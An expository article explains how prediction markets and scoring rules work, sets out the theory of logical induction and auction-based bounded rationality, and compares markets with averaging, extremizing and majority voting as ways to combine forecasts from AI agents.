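# What real prediction markets teach about combining AI reasoners through markets

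## How prediction markets and groups of AI agents produce a forecast

People who need a forecast can often consult many forecasters but can act on only one number. The forecasters may be humans or AI agents, which are language models that give answers, place bets or argue. Each has seen only part of the evidence, has limited time to think, and makes mistakes. Should they trade, vote or argue to produce a single probability?

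A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay 1 if a stated event happens and 0 if it does not, so the price can be read as a probability. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) traces research on these markets back to one at the University of Iowa, which forecast the vote shares in the 1988 US presidential election better than opinion polls did. Theorists have since used the idea to describe a single mind. For example, the beliefs of a "logical inductor" are the prices in an imaginary market. AI researchers have also begun to let language models trade with each other.

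Users bet real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two major platforms. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) puts their combined trading on the 2026 US midterm elections at $2.7 billion. On Manifold, users bet mainly with mana, a play currency they cannot convert to cash, and anyone can write a question for others to bet on.

### Contracts and the order book

*Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if health authorities confirm avian flu in the United States before a set date. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% and cares only about average profit values the contract at 30 cents, and so expects to profit by buying at 20 cents or selling at 40. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so each trade moves the price toward the trader's estimate. After the date, the outcome is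 decided, which is called settlement, and the holders of the winning side collect.

Polymarket's documentation explains how two traders can together fund the $1 paid to a winning share. If one offers $0.60 for a Yes share and the other offers $0.40 for a No share, the platform combines the two sums and issues one share of each kind. Exactly one of the shares will be worth $1, so the platform takes no risk.

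Both real-money platforms do this matching with an order book, a public list of unaccepted offers. A trader who posts an offer and waits is a maker. A trader who accepts an offer already on the list is a taker, and trades immediately but at the maker's price. Kalshi's trader's guide defines liquidity as how easy it is to trade. Makers supply the liquidity that takers use up.

Bürgi and colleagues give an example from Kalshi. On May 7, 2025, six days before the release of the official US inflation figure for April, traders could bet on whether monthly inflation would exceed 0.3%. A taker could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. Buying No at 72 cents amounts to selling Yes at 28, so the best bid for Yes was 28 cents and the best ask was 32. Only $33.60 worth of Yes contracts was available at 32 cents, and a bigger buyer would have had to pay 33 cents for the rest. A trader who believed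 the chance was 31% had no reason to accept either offer, but could become a maker by bidding, say, 30 cents for Yes and hoping that somebody accepted.

Kalshi and Polymarket use different prices to represent the market's probability. Kalshi displays the price of the last trade, which was 28 cents in this example. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, here 30 cents, but uses the last trade when the gap exceeds 10 cents. The two methods nearly agree in a busy market but can differ a good deal in a quiet one. Fees also make the price a slightly less exact measure of probability. Bürgi and colleagues found that through April 2025 Kalshi charged takers 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price, or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract before rounding. Kalshi has since begun to charge makers too.

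### The automated market maker

An order book works only if enough people use it, because a lone trader with good information may find nobody to trade with. Chen and Pennock point to another problem, which economists call the no-trade theorem. In an order book, one trader's gain is another's loss, so a perfectly rational trader should suspect that anyone willing to take the other side knows something, and should decline to trade.

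An automated market maker removes both obstacles. It is a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade, changing the price by a fixed formula. It can lose money, so someone has to fund it. Its losses go to the traders as a group, so even rational traders have something to win.

The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. It starts from a cost function:

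C(q) = b log( Σᵢ exp(qᵢ/b) )

Here qᵢ is the number of shares of outcome i that traders hold, "log" is the natural logarithm, and b is the liquidity parameter, a number that the sponsor chooses beforehand. A trader who changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of the next tiny fraction of a share in outcome i is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b)

These prices always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities should.

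*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) uses markets among AI agents with b = 100 and two outcomes. Before anyone trades in such a market, both quantities are zero, both prices are 0.50, and C is 100 × log 2, or about 69.3. Under the price formula, a trader who wants to raise the price of Yes to 0.70 must buy 100 × log(0.70/0.30), or about 84.7, Yes shares. This raises C to about 120.4, and the trader pays the difference, about 51.1. The average price per share is about 0.60, between the starting and final prices.

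If the event happens, the trader's shares pay 84.7 and the market maker loses about 33.6. If it does not, the market maker keeps the 51.1. If other traders push the price up to 0.90 and the event happens, the market maker's total loss rises to about 58.8. The loss never exceeds b log 2, about 69.3, however close to 1 the price climbs. With m outcomes that begin at equal prices, the limit is b log m. A larger b makes the price harder to move and raises the limit in proportion, so sponsors have to weigh these two effects against each other, especially when they expect few traders.

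Manifold uses a different formula. According to its help pages, trades go first to other users' standing offers and then to an automated market maker. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, describe the market maker's method, the constant-product rule. The market maker holds a stock of Yes shares and a stock of No shares. When a trader pays 50 mana for Yes shares, the market maker adds 50 new shares to each stock, then gives the trader enough Yes shares to return the product of the two stocks to its value before the trade. If each stock starts at 100 shares, the trader gets about 83.3 Yes shares and the price rises from 0.50 to about 0.69. This is close to the result of the LMSR trade above, although the two formulas differ in general.

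### Why the formula rewards a true belief

A trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance, and who will trade only once, expects each Yes share to pay 0.70 on average. The first shares cost about 0.50, and later ones cost 0.60 and then 0.65. Each is a good buy until the price reaches 0.70, after which shares cost more than the trader thinks they are worth. The table shows the results for four stopping points, again with b = 100 and a starting price of 0.50.

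| Price at which the trader stops | Result if the event happens | Result if it does not | Average result, given a 70% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +18.2 | −22.3 | +6.1 |
| 0.70 | +33.6 | −51.1 | +8.2 |
| 0.80 | +47.0 | −91.6 | +5.4 |
| 0.90 | +58.8 | −160.9 | −7.1 |

This mechanism is based on an older device, the scoring rule, which pays a forecaster according to the probability they stated and what then happened. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters earn the most on average by stating their probabilities honestly. The logarithmic rule, which pays b times the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome (plus a constant), is proper. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) turned this rule into a market by letting anyone replace the current forecast if they agree to pay the previous forecaster's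 score. With b = 100, a trader who moves the forecast from 0.50 to 0.70 receives 100 × log(0.70/0.50), or 33.6, if the event happens and loses 51.1 if it does not, the same amounts as in the share purchase. The payments between successive forecasters cancel, so what the sponsor owes depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people traded.

The argument assumes that the trader cares only about average profit and not about risk, has enough money, and trades only once. Money can be a limit in practice. Each agent in the experiment by Begin and colleagues began with $100, which at b = 100 is enough to move the price from 0.50 to about 0.82, so an agent that was 95% sure could not have moved it to 0.95 in a single trade. A trader who expects to come back may do better by bluffing, which means pushing the price the wrong way, letting others follow, and then profiting from the correction.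 Chen and Pennock therefore describe market scoring rules as encouraging honesty only in traders who don't look beyond the current trade.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is one measure for judging a set of probabilities once the outcomes are known, whatever method produced them. It is how closely the probabilities match how often the events happened. Of 100 contracts that traded at 60 cents, about 60 should pay out; if only 45 do, the price was too high. To check a whole market, researchers group its contracts by price and compare each price with the share of contracts that paid out.

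A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Suppose five of ten questions turn out Yes. A forecaster who says 50% on every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely. A second forecaster says 80% on five of the questions, four of which turn out Yes, and 20% on the other five, one of which turns out Yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and much more informative.

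The Brier score captures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 if the event happens, since the gap is 0.30, and 0.49 if it does not. Over the ten questions, the forecaster who always said 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, while the bolder one has 0.16. Exaggerating worsens the expected score here too, because the Brier score is a form of the quadratic rule, another proper scoring rule. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 from forecasting 70% and 0.25 from forecasting 90%.

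### Four ways to combine AI agents

The simplest method is averaging. Each agent states a probability separately, and the mean or median becomes the group's forecast. In a majority vote, each agent picks an answer, and the most common one becomes the group's answer. In multi-agent debate, the agents answer, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again for some number of rounds. In a market, the agents bet, and the last price is the forecast.

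In the AI market run by Begin and colleagues, ten agents trade in random order for three rounds on each question. Each agent sees the current price and states how confident it is in its preferred answer. If its confidence exceeds the price of that answer, it spends a share of its wealth equal to the gap, up to a cap of 95%. For example, an agent that is 90% sure when the price is 0.50 stakes $40 of its starting $100, which moves the price to about 0.66. Winnings carry over across a run of 50 questions, so agents that have been right have more to bet later. Begin and colleagues call this betting rule a heuristic. It does not move the price all the way to the agent's belief, as a profit-maximizing trader with enough money would under the LMSR argument.

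*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) gives a practical reason for using an automated market maker in such experiments. A language model keeps no memory between calls and cannot wait for someone to accept its offer. Galanis's markets also use the LMSR with the equivalent of b = 100. Each round, a program writes each trader a new prompt that lists the past trades, the trader's holdings and how various purchases would change the price. The model replies with an order to buy, sell or hold.

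### Pooling information and cancelling errors

Writers on forecasting use the word "aggregation" for two jobs, and a method can be good at one and poor at the other.

One job of a prediction market or group of AI agents is to pool information that different members hold. In one set-up that Galanis tested, three traders bet on whether a company will reach a profit target, which it will do only if sales are high in all three of its countries. Sales in each country have an independent 50% chance of being high. Each trader has a private signal, which shows whether sales are high in one of the countries and which the other traders can't see. If all three signals are good, the company is certain to reach its target, but no trader knows this. Each sees one good signal and works out a 25% chance that the other two are also good, so each would answer 25% if asked alone. Averaging their answers still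 gives 25%, and a majority vote does worse because all three would wrongly vote No.

Trading can do better here. The first trader moves the price to 0.25. The second can infer that the first had a good signal, because a bad one would have sent the price to 0. The second also has a good signal, so it moves the price to 0.50. The third reasons the same way and moves it to 1, or as close as the formula allows. This works only if the traders draw these inferences and trust that the others are trading on their true beliefs. In a debate, they could tell each other what they had seen, provided they were honest.

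The other job is to cancel independent errors. Here all the forecasters have the same evidence, but each sometimes misjudges it. In the experiment by Begin and colleagues, for example, all the agents saw the same question with the same two possible answers, and none had a private signal. A plain vote is enough in this case, because nobody has to infer anything from anyone else's behavior. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. But if all three go wrong on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent.

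## The case for markets as a model of a limited reasoner

Some theorists describe a single reasoner's beliefs as the prices in an imaginary market whose traders are computer programs that profit from mistakes in the prices. The theory began as an attempt to fill a gap in probability theory, which gives no guidance on how to bet on a fact that one could work out but has not yet.

### Why probability theory cannot price a digit of pi

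Suppose someone offers a bet that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Most people would put the chance at about 10%, since there are ten possible digits and they know nothing that favors any of them. This answer violates the laws of probability, under which B must be at least as probable as A if A implies B. If the digit is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain of the digit. If the digit is not a 7, the probability must be 0. The only way to find out which probability is correct is to compute the digit.

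In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues use this digit to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Someone watching a computer run a known program may be unsure what it will print because the input depended on a coin toss they did not see. Or they may know the input but not have had time to work through the program. Seeing the coin removes the first kind of uncertainty, and Bayes' theorem describes how beliefs should change. Removing the second kind takes thought rather than observation, and Bayes' theorem does not cover it because the theorem assumes all the thinking is already done.

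The statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem in the 1960s. To obey the theory, a person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the problem "entirely general", since it arises with every logical consequence of what a person knows. The security of a cipher may also be a purely mathematical question, but people still have to act on their best guess. People are bounded reasoners, meaning that their computing power is limited and they can be unsure even of facts that follow from what they know.

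A bounded reasoner needs probabilities for A and B before anyone has proved that A implies B. Relaxing the law about A and B until there is a proof doesn't determine what those probabilities should be.

Garrabrant and colleagues start instead from the usual betting argument for the laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the reasoner but together lose money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's probabilities must not allow one. A bounded reasoner can't meet this standard, because a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Anyone who has computed the 87,653rd digit can take money without risk from someone who bets on it at 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow their reasoner to lose some money to better-informed bookmakers, but not to lose money without limit to any betting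 strategy that a reasonably fast program could carry out.

### Sentences as contracts

In logical induction, every sentence of a formal language becomes a contract worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The language might be arithmetic, which can also express claims about what a computer program will output. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence, and that price is its current belief.

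The market settles through a "deductive process", which outputs a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the process has listed by day n every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues also compare it to mathematicians submitting computer-checked proofs to a shared database. The process is slow, and a good reasoner's prices should approach the truth well before the proofs appear.

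A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a rule that turns the history of prices, including today's, into orders to buy and sell. For example, one strategy compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation ("it is not the case that it is not the case that..."), which means the same thing. If the prices are 40 and 45 cents, the strategy buys 0.05 shares of the cheaper contract and sells 0.05 of the more expensive one. The trade makes money whether or not the sentence is true, and the program needs no information about the sentence's subject.

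Traders must be efficiently computable, which here means that the time they take to produce day n's strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Their strategies must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price causes only a small change in the order. The rule "buy one share below 50 cents, otherwise sell one" is not continuous, because the order jumps from buying to selling at 50 cents.

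Trading strategies must be continuous because some sentences are about the market itself. One example is "My price today is below 50 cents," which is true and worth buying if its price is below 50 cents, and false and worth selling otherwise. No price would satisfy traders that switched abruptly from buying to selling. A continuous strategy that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between, so the market can settle at that price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of a series of such sentences approach 50 cents.

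### What counts as exploiting the market

A trader may hold contracts for a long time before anyone proves or refutes the sentences, so the theory needs a way to value unsettled holdings. It does this with "worlds". A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. On day n a world is plausible if it agrees with everything the deductive process has output so far and obeys the simple rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader's net worth on day n, according to a world W, is

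Σᵢ Σ_φ Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ))

Here φ is a sentence, i runs over the days up to n, Tᵢ(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the trader bought on day i (negative if it sold), and Pᵢ(φ) is that day's price. W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in that world and 0 if false. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all the worlds that were plausible on each day, are bounded below but not above, meaning that the trader risks a limited sum and can gain without limit.

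Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process outputs the sentence on day 10. Until then, some plausible worlds count it as false, so after nine purchases the trader could be down by as much as $4.50. From day 10, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead and its profit is still growing by 50 cents a day, so it has exploited the market.

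A trader can profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for $5 in all. The axioms can prove neither sentence but do prove that at least one of them is true. Once that proof appears, the twenty shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) credits this use of plausible worlds with giving undecided sentences sensible probabilities. It contrasts this with a simpler market whose contracts pay only on proof, where a price would measure how likely a sentence is to be provable rather than true.

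A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain intuitively why this should produce good beliefs. If some fast method can detect a pattern in the truth values of sentences, then some trader uses that method. That trader would profit forever if the prices kept ignoring the pattern, so the prices of a logical inductor must come to reflect it.

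### How the program sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that computes prices no efficient trader can exploit, which proves that such prices exist.

The program first gives each trader a budget. Suppose a trader has a budget of $2, and in some plausible world its trades so far have lost $1.50. Today's proposed trade could lose another $1 in that world. The program halves the trade, so the trader can lose only its remaining 50 cents. If the trader's original plan would already have lost the whole budget in a world that was plausible at the time, the program cancels all its later trades.

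A budget of $2 might stop a trader that needed to risk $3 before its profits arrived. The program therefore runs a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget and combines all the copies into one trader, the "trading firm". To list the traders, it goes through every pair of a program and a time limit. If a trader's program fails to produce a valid strategy in time, that trader makes no trade that day. Trader number k joins on day k, so the firm never runs infinitely many programs at once. The firm makes the trades of the copy of trader k with budget b, multiplied by 2^(−k−b).

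These weights keep the firm's losses small. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, or b × 2^(−k−b) after scaling, and these maximum losses add up to $2 over all traders and budgets. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies could too. The firm makes that copy's trades at a fixed fraction of their size, and the rest of the firm can lose no more than $2, so the firm would also make unlimited profits. Therefore, if the firm can't exploit the prices, no efficient trader can.

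The last part of the program is a market maker. Automated market makers on platforms such as Manifold change a price after somebody trades, but this one examines the firm's strategy before posting any prices and searches for prices at which the firm would not want to trade. Suppose the firm contains two traders trading one contract with price P. One wants to buy 10 × (0.80 − P) shares and the other 5 × (0.20 − P), where a negative number means selling. At 60 cents the first buys two shares and the second sells two, so the firm's net order is zero. This price is an average of 0.80 and 0.20 in which the trader with the larger orders counts twice as much. A trader that can afford larger orders therefore has more influence on the price. Wealth also affects the influence of a Kelly bettor, who stakes the share of its wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of that wealth.

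With many contracts, each order may depend on all the prices, and a solution is harder to find. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a rule that adjusts every price at once:

new price = old price + number of shares the firm would buy at the old prices

The rule replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. The rule is continuous because the strategies are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only contracts that cost $1 and sells only contracts that cost nothing, so none of its trades can make a profit in any world.

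The exact solution may involve numbers that a computer cannot write down exactly. The program therefore tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever world is the real one. The firm can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, so its gains never total more than $1. It therefore cannot exploit the market, which means that no efficient trader can.

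### Why the price of a remote digit must approach 10%

The same reasoning shows how such a market handles claims about the digits of pi. Suppose sentence n states that a certain digit of pi is a 7, and the position of that digit grows extremely fast with n. Every trader can write down sentence n by day n, but the deductive process settles it only much later. Suppose also that the digits look random to every trader, so that no rule a trader could use picks out positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Mathematicians generally expect this to be true but have not proved it.

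Suppose the market keeps pricing these sentences at 6 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then buy a share in a later sentence. After 1,000 settled shares, it has spent $60 and collected about $100. If the market keeps pricing them at 15 cents instead, a trader that sells one share at a time takes in $150 and pays out about $100 over 1,000 shares. Either way, the profit grows without limit while the trader never has more than one unsettled share, so the prices would not be those of a logical inductor.

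The trader has to wait because, if it bought a share every day, it might hold thousands of unsettled shares, all of them worthless in some plausible worlds. Its possible losses would be unlimited, so it would not count as exploiting the market, however good its average bet. The sentences must therefore settle eventually, though they may take any length of time. The trader in the actual proof also reduces its orders smoothly as the price nears 10 cents, to satisfy the continuity requirement.

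So as n grows, the price of sentence n on day n approaches 10 cents. Once the deductive process reaches a sentence, its price goes to $0 or $1. If a fast rule did pick out positions where a fifth of the digits were 7s, a trader could use it to buy at 10 cents, and the prices at those positions would have to approach 20 cents.

### What else follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many results by supposing that the prices lack some good property, then constructing a trader that would profit from the lack.

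The price of every sentence approaches a final value. If a price swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, making a riskless 20 cents each time. The final prices also obey the laws of probability, a property called coherence in the limit. The price of every provable sentence goes to $1, and the price of every refutable sentence goes to $0. If two sentences cannot both be true, the final price of "one or the other" is the sum of their final prices, since otherwise a trader could buy whichever side was cheaper and sell the other. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its final price lies strictly between $0 and $1.

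Simpler methods can also reach coherence in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that logical inductors are attractive mainly because they assign reasonable probabilities to statements before they are proved. If a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, then for large enough n, the prices of the three possible outputs on input n add up to nearly $1 by day n, long before anyone could finish running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them, even when he couldn't check the later ones.

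Take all the sentences that the market priced at about 80% when their turn came. By the calibration theorem, if the share of them that are true approaches a fixed value, that value is about 80%. But the share may never approach one. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a group are true or all are false, depending on a remote digit of pi. The right price for each sentence is 50%. Yet near the end of a large group, most of the sentences so far have turned out the same way, so even a sensible reasoner looks badly calibrated. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the share returns again and again to the right value.

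A stronger result holds when feedback is quick. Suppose a trader uses some rule to select sentences from the series, and can learn whether each one is true before the market prices the next one selected. Then the average gap between price and truth on the selected sentences shrinks to zero. This rules out a market that stays calibrated by pricing every sentence at 50%. If a fast rule could separate the likely sentences from the unlikely ones, a trader would use it to profit from those prices.

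Garrabrant and colleagues think the theory works partly because it uses traders, where other methods use forecasters. Many machine learning methods combine forecasters and give more weight to those with good records, but each forecaster must have an opinion about what will happen. A trader can contribute much less. If a sentence costs 30 cents and its negation costs 40, a trader can buy both for 70 cents and be sure of $1. This corrects an inconsistency in the prices, even if the trader has no idea which sentence is true. Because traders see the combined prices, each can add one small correction to what the others have contributed.

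### The theory's admitted limits

All these guarantees apply only in the long run. If every price were set to 0 on the 23rd day, the sequence of prices would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profit from one bad day. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence, when its price will rise above a chosen level and stay there. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is known to be impossible.

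The method also wastes computing power. It runs an ever-growing list of mostly useless traders and finds its prices by brute-force search. Nor can a user direct it to concentrate on one question, such as a particular conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and call it a partial solution. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every computable hypothesis and which no computer can fully carry out. Practical machine learning methods nevertheless use the same basic approach of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones.

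Logical induction still appears in the theoretical literature. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. The survey applies it to a program that must judge how likely another program is to cooperate while the search for a proof continues.

### An auction that chooses actions

A logical inductor has beliefs but does not act on them. A natural way to make it act is to choose the action with the highest expected reward according to its prices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) explains that this method has trouble with claims about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, because the agent sees the reward only for the action it took. The paper therefore develops a separate theory, partly inspired by logical induction, in which programs compete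 to direct the agent's choices.

Their central example is a choice between an option that pays the value of a remote binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, and one that pays 0.6 for certain. Standard decision theory requires the agent to compute the digit and choose accordingly. If the agent cannot compute it and no quick method predicts it better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a theory that supports this judgment.

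In this theory, the agent faces a long series of such choices. It has a list of "hypotheses", programs that each recommend an option and state a reward for it, called the promise. For each choice, the agent holds an auction in which every hypothesis bids its promise, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives whatever reward the agent gets.

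Suppose that three hypotheses each have a wealth of 1:

| Hypothesis | Recommended option | Promise | Average result each time it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | The certain 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Cautious | The digit of pi | 0.49 | +0.01 |
| Exaggerated | The digit of pi | 0.90 | −0.40 |

The exaggerated hypothesis wins the first auction and pays 0.90. If the digit is 0, it receives nothing and can bid at most its remaining 0.10 in the next auction, so the sure hypothesis wins with a bid of 0.60. If the digit is 1, the exaggerated hypothesis gains 0.10 and wins again, but it loses 0.40 per win on average and soon runs short of money. The sure hypothesis gets back the 0.60 it pays every time, so it can keep winning. If the certain option paid only 0.40, the cautious hypothesis would outbid the sure one and keep its wealth, and the agent would learn to take the digit.

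A good hypothesis might go broke through bad luck, so the agent also gives every hypothesis a small allowance each round. In one schedule that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n, starting once n exceeds i. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so the agent never gives up on any of them permanently. But the allowances shrink, so tests of bad hypotheses become rare. If the exaggerated hypothesis is third on the list and has 0.10 left in round 100, it won't have the 0.60 it needs to compete with the sure hypothesis again until about round 9,000.

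Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two conditions. The first is that it does not overestimate, meaning that in the long run its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards. The auction satisfies this because hypotheses can overpay only with money from their allowances. Under the schedule above, the allowances for the first 1,000 rounds total about 9.9, so if the hypotheses start with no wealth, the average overestimate over those rounds is at most about 0.01.

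The second condition is that the agent must have good reason to ignore a hypothesis. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must repeatedly test it by following its advice. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit. Otherwise, the agent has to raise its estimate to match the promise.

Together these conditions guarantee the agent a minimum average reward in the long run. If a fast program can always identify an option that gives a reward of at least a certain amount, the agent's average is at least that amount. If an option's rewards look random to the agent, with a known average, the agent does at least as well as that average. In the pi example, the agent takes the certain 0.6 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

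The theory can handle options whose rewards depend on the agent's own decision. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 if it does not. An agent that always knew the value of both options and chose the better one would face a contradiction, since each choice would make the other option better. The auction avoids this contradiction because the second option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, so hypotheses that recommend it lose money and the agent learns to take the first.

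The limits are similar to those of logical induction. The agent may behave badly for a long time before it learns. With the allowances above, the tenth hypothesis on the list would need more than 10^44 rounds to save up a wealth of 1 from its allowance alone. The agent also aims only at the reward in the current round and ignores how its choices affect later rounds. It needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice in advance and always promise a reward of 1 for an option the agent won't choose, so the agent would never test it.

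### What the proofs assume

Neither theory assumes that its traders are clever or honest. A logical inductor's traders include every foolish strategy as well as every good one, and budgets limit the damage the foolish ones can do. But the good strategies must be included, and in the theory a program ensures this by going through all possible traders in order. The operator of a real market, whether among people or AI agents, cannot do that and has to assume that the right traders will turn up.

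Most of the other assumptions are at least partly design choices, because the operator can set the rules. The rule against outside money matters because the market maker in a logical inductor limits only the trading firm's total profit. If one trader could keep losing money and bringing in more, its losses could cancel another trader's gains in that total. The second trader could then exploit the prices forever while the firm as a whole earned nothing.

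Trading costs also weaken the argument. If a contract on a digit of pi is priced at 9 cents and the right price is 10, a trader who buys it gains 1 cent per share on average. With a fee of 2 cents per share, the trader would lose money on average, so nobody would have a reason to correct the price.

| Assumption | Why the proofs need it | Design choice or claim about traders? |
|---|---|---|
| The traders include every efficient strategy | Some trader must be able to profit from each lasting mistake in the prices | Claim about traders |
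| Traders have fixed budgets or allowances and no outside money | Bad strategies must run out of influence, and their losses must not hide another trader's gains | Design choice |
| Everyone trades at one price, with no fee and no gap between buying and selling prices | Even a small mistake must be worth correcting | Design choice, although in an order book the gap also depends on the traders |
| The claims that traders learn from eventually settle | Traders must be able to collect their winnings and bet again without unlimited risk | Design choice, as far as the operator can choose questions that will settle |
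| The market runs for as long as learning takes | The theorems give no useful deadline for good prices or good choices | The operator chooses how many questions to ask; that this is enough is a claim about how fast traders learn |

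## The case for averaging or voting on separate answers

The market theories depend on some trader being able to profit from any lasting mistake in prices. A poll doesn't depend on this, because the organizer asks each forecaster for a probability and combines the answers with a formula. Forecasters don't need money or have to work out why the last price moved. Supporters of polls argue that a good formula recovers most of the information that trading would have revealed, and that an organizer gains more by choosing better forecasters than by building a market for the existing ones.

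### Formulas for combining probabilities

The simplest formula is the mean, which never has a worse Brier score than the forecasters do on average. Suppose one forecaster says 60%, another says 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while the mean forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. If the event does not happen, their scores average 0.585 and the mean forecast scores 0.5625. In both cases the mean forecast is better by 0.0225, which is the variance of the two forecasts, so the gain is larger when the forecasters disagree more. The mean may still do worse than the best forecaster.

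Other formulas can improve on the mean. The table shows the results of five of them for a group whose members say 60%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 95%.

| Formula | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean | 75% |
| Median | 70% |
| Log-odds mean | 78% |
| Mean, with the 95% forecaster counted four times | 82.5% |
| Mean, then extremized with a = 1.5 | 84% |

The median is the middle answer, so one extreme forecast can't move it far. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) found the median more robust than the mean when three AI models estimated weights and prices from photographs. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes the log-odds mean, which converts each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), averages the results and converts back. The conversion spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, so confident forecasts affect the result more. Weighting by track record gives more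 influence to forecasters who have done well before, such as the one counted four times in the table.

Extremizing pushes an average away from 50%. The usual formula is

p* = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average and a is a number above 1. In the table, the mean of 75% amounts to odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power 1.5 gives odds of about 5.2 to 1, or 84%.

Organizers extremize because each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each finds a separate clue that raises the odds to 3 to 1. Each says 75%, so their average is also 75%. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%, which is what extremizing with a = 2 gives. But if both forecasters found the same clue, 75% is already right and a should be 1. The best value of a depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, and organizers have to estimate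 it from past questions.

### The arithmetic of majority voting

When each participant gives an answer without a probability, the organizer can take a vote. The classic argument for voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose five voters are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 34.6%. The chance of exactly four is 25.9%, and of all five 7.8%, so the majority is right 68.3% of the time. With 25 such voters, the majority is right about 85% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

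By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member if the members are usually wrong. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time. The theorem also requires members to make mistakes independently, which AI agents with similar training may not do.

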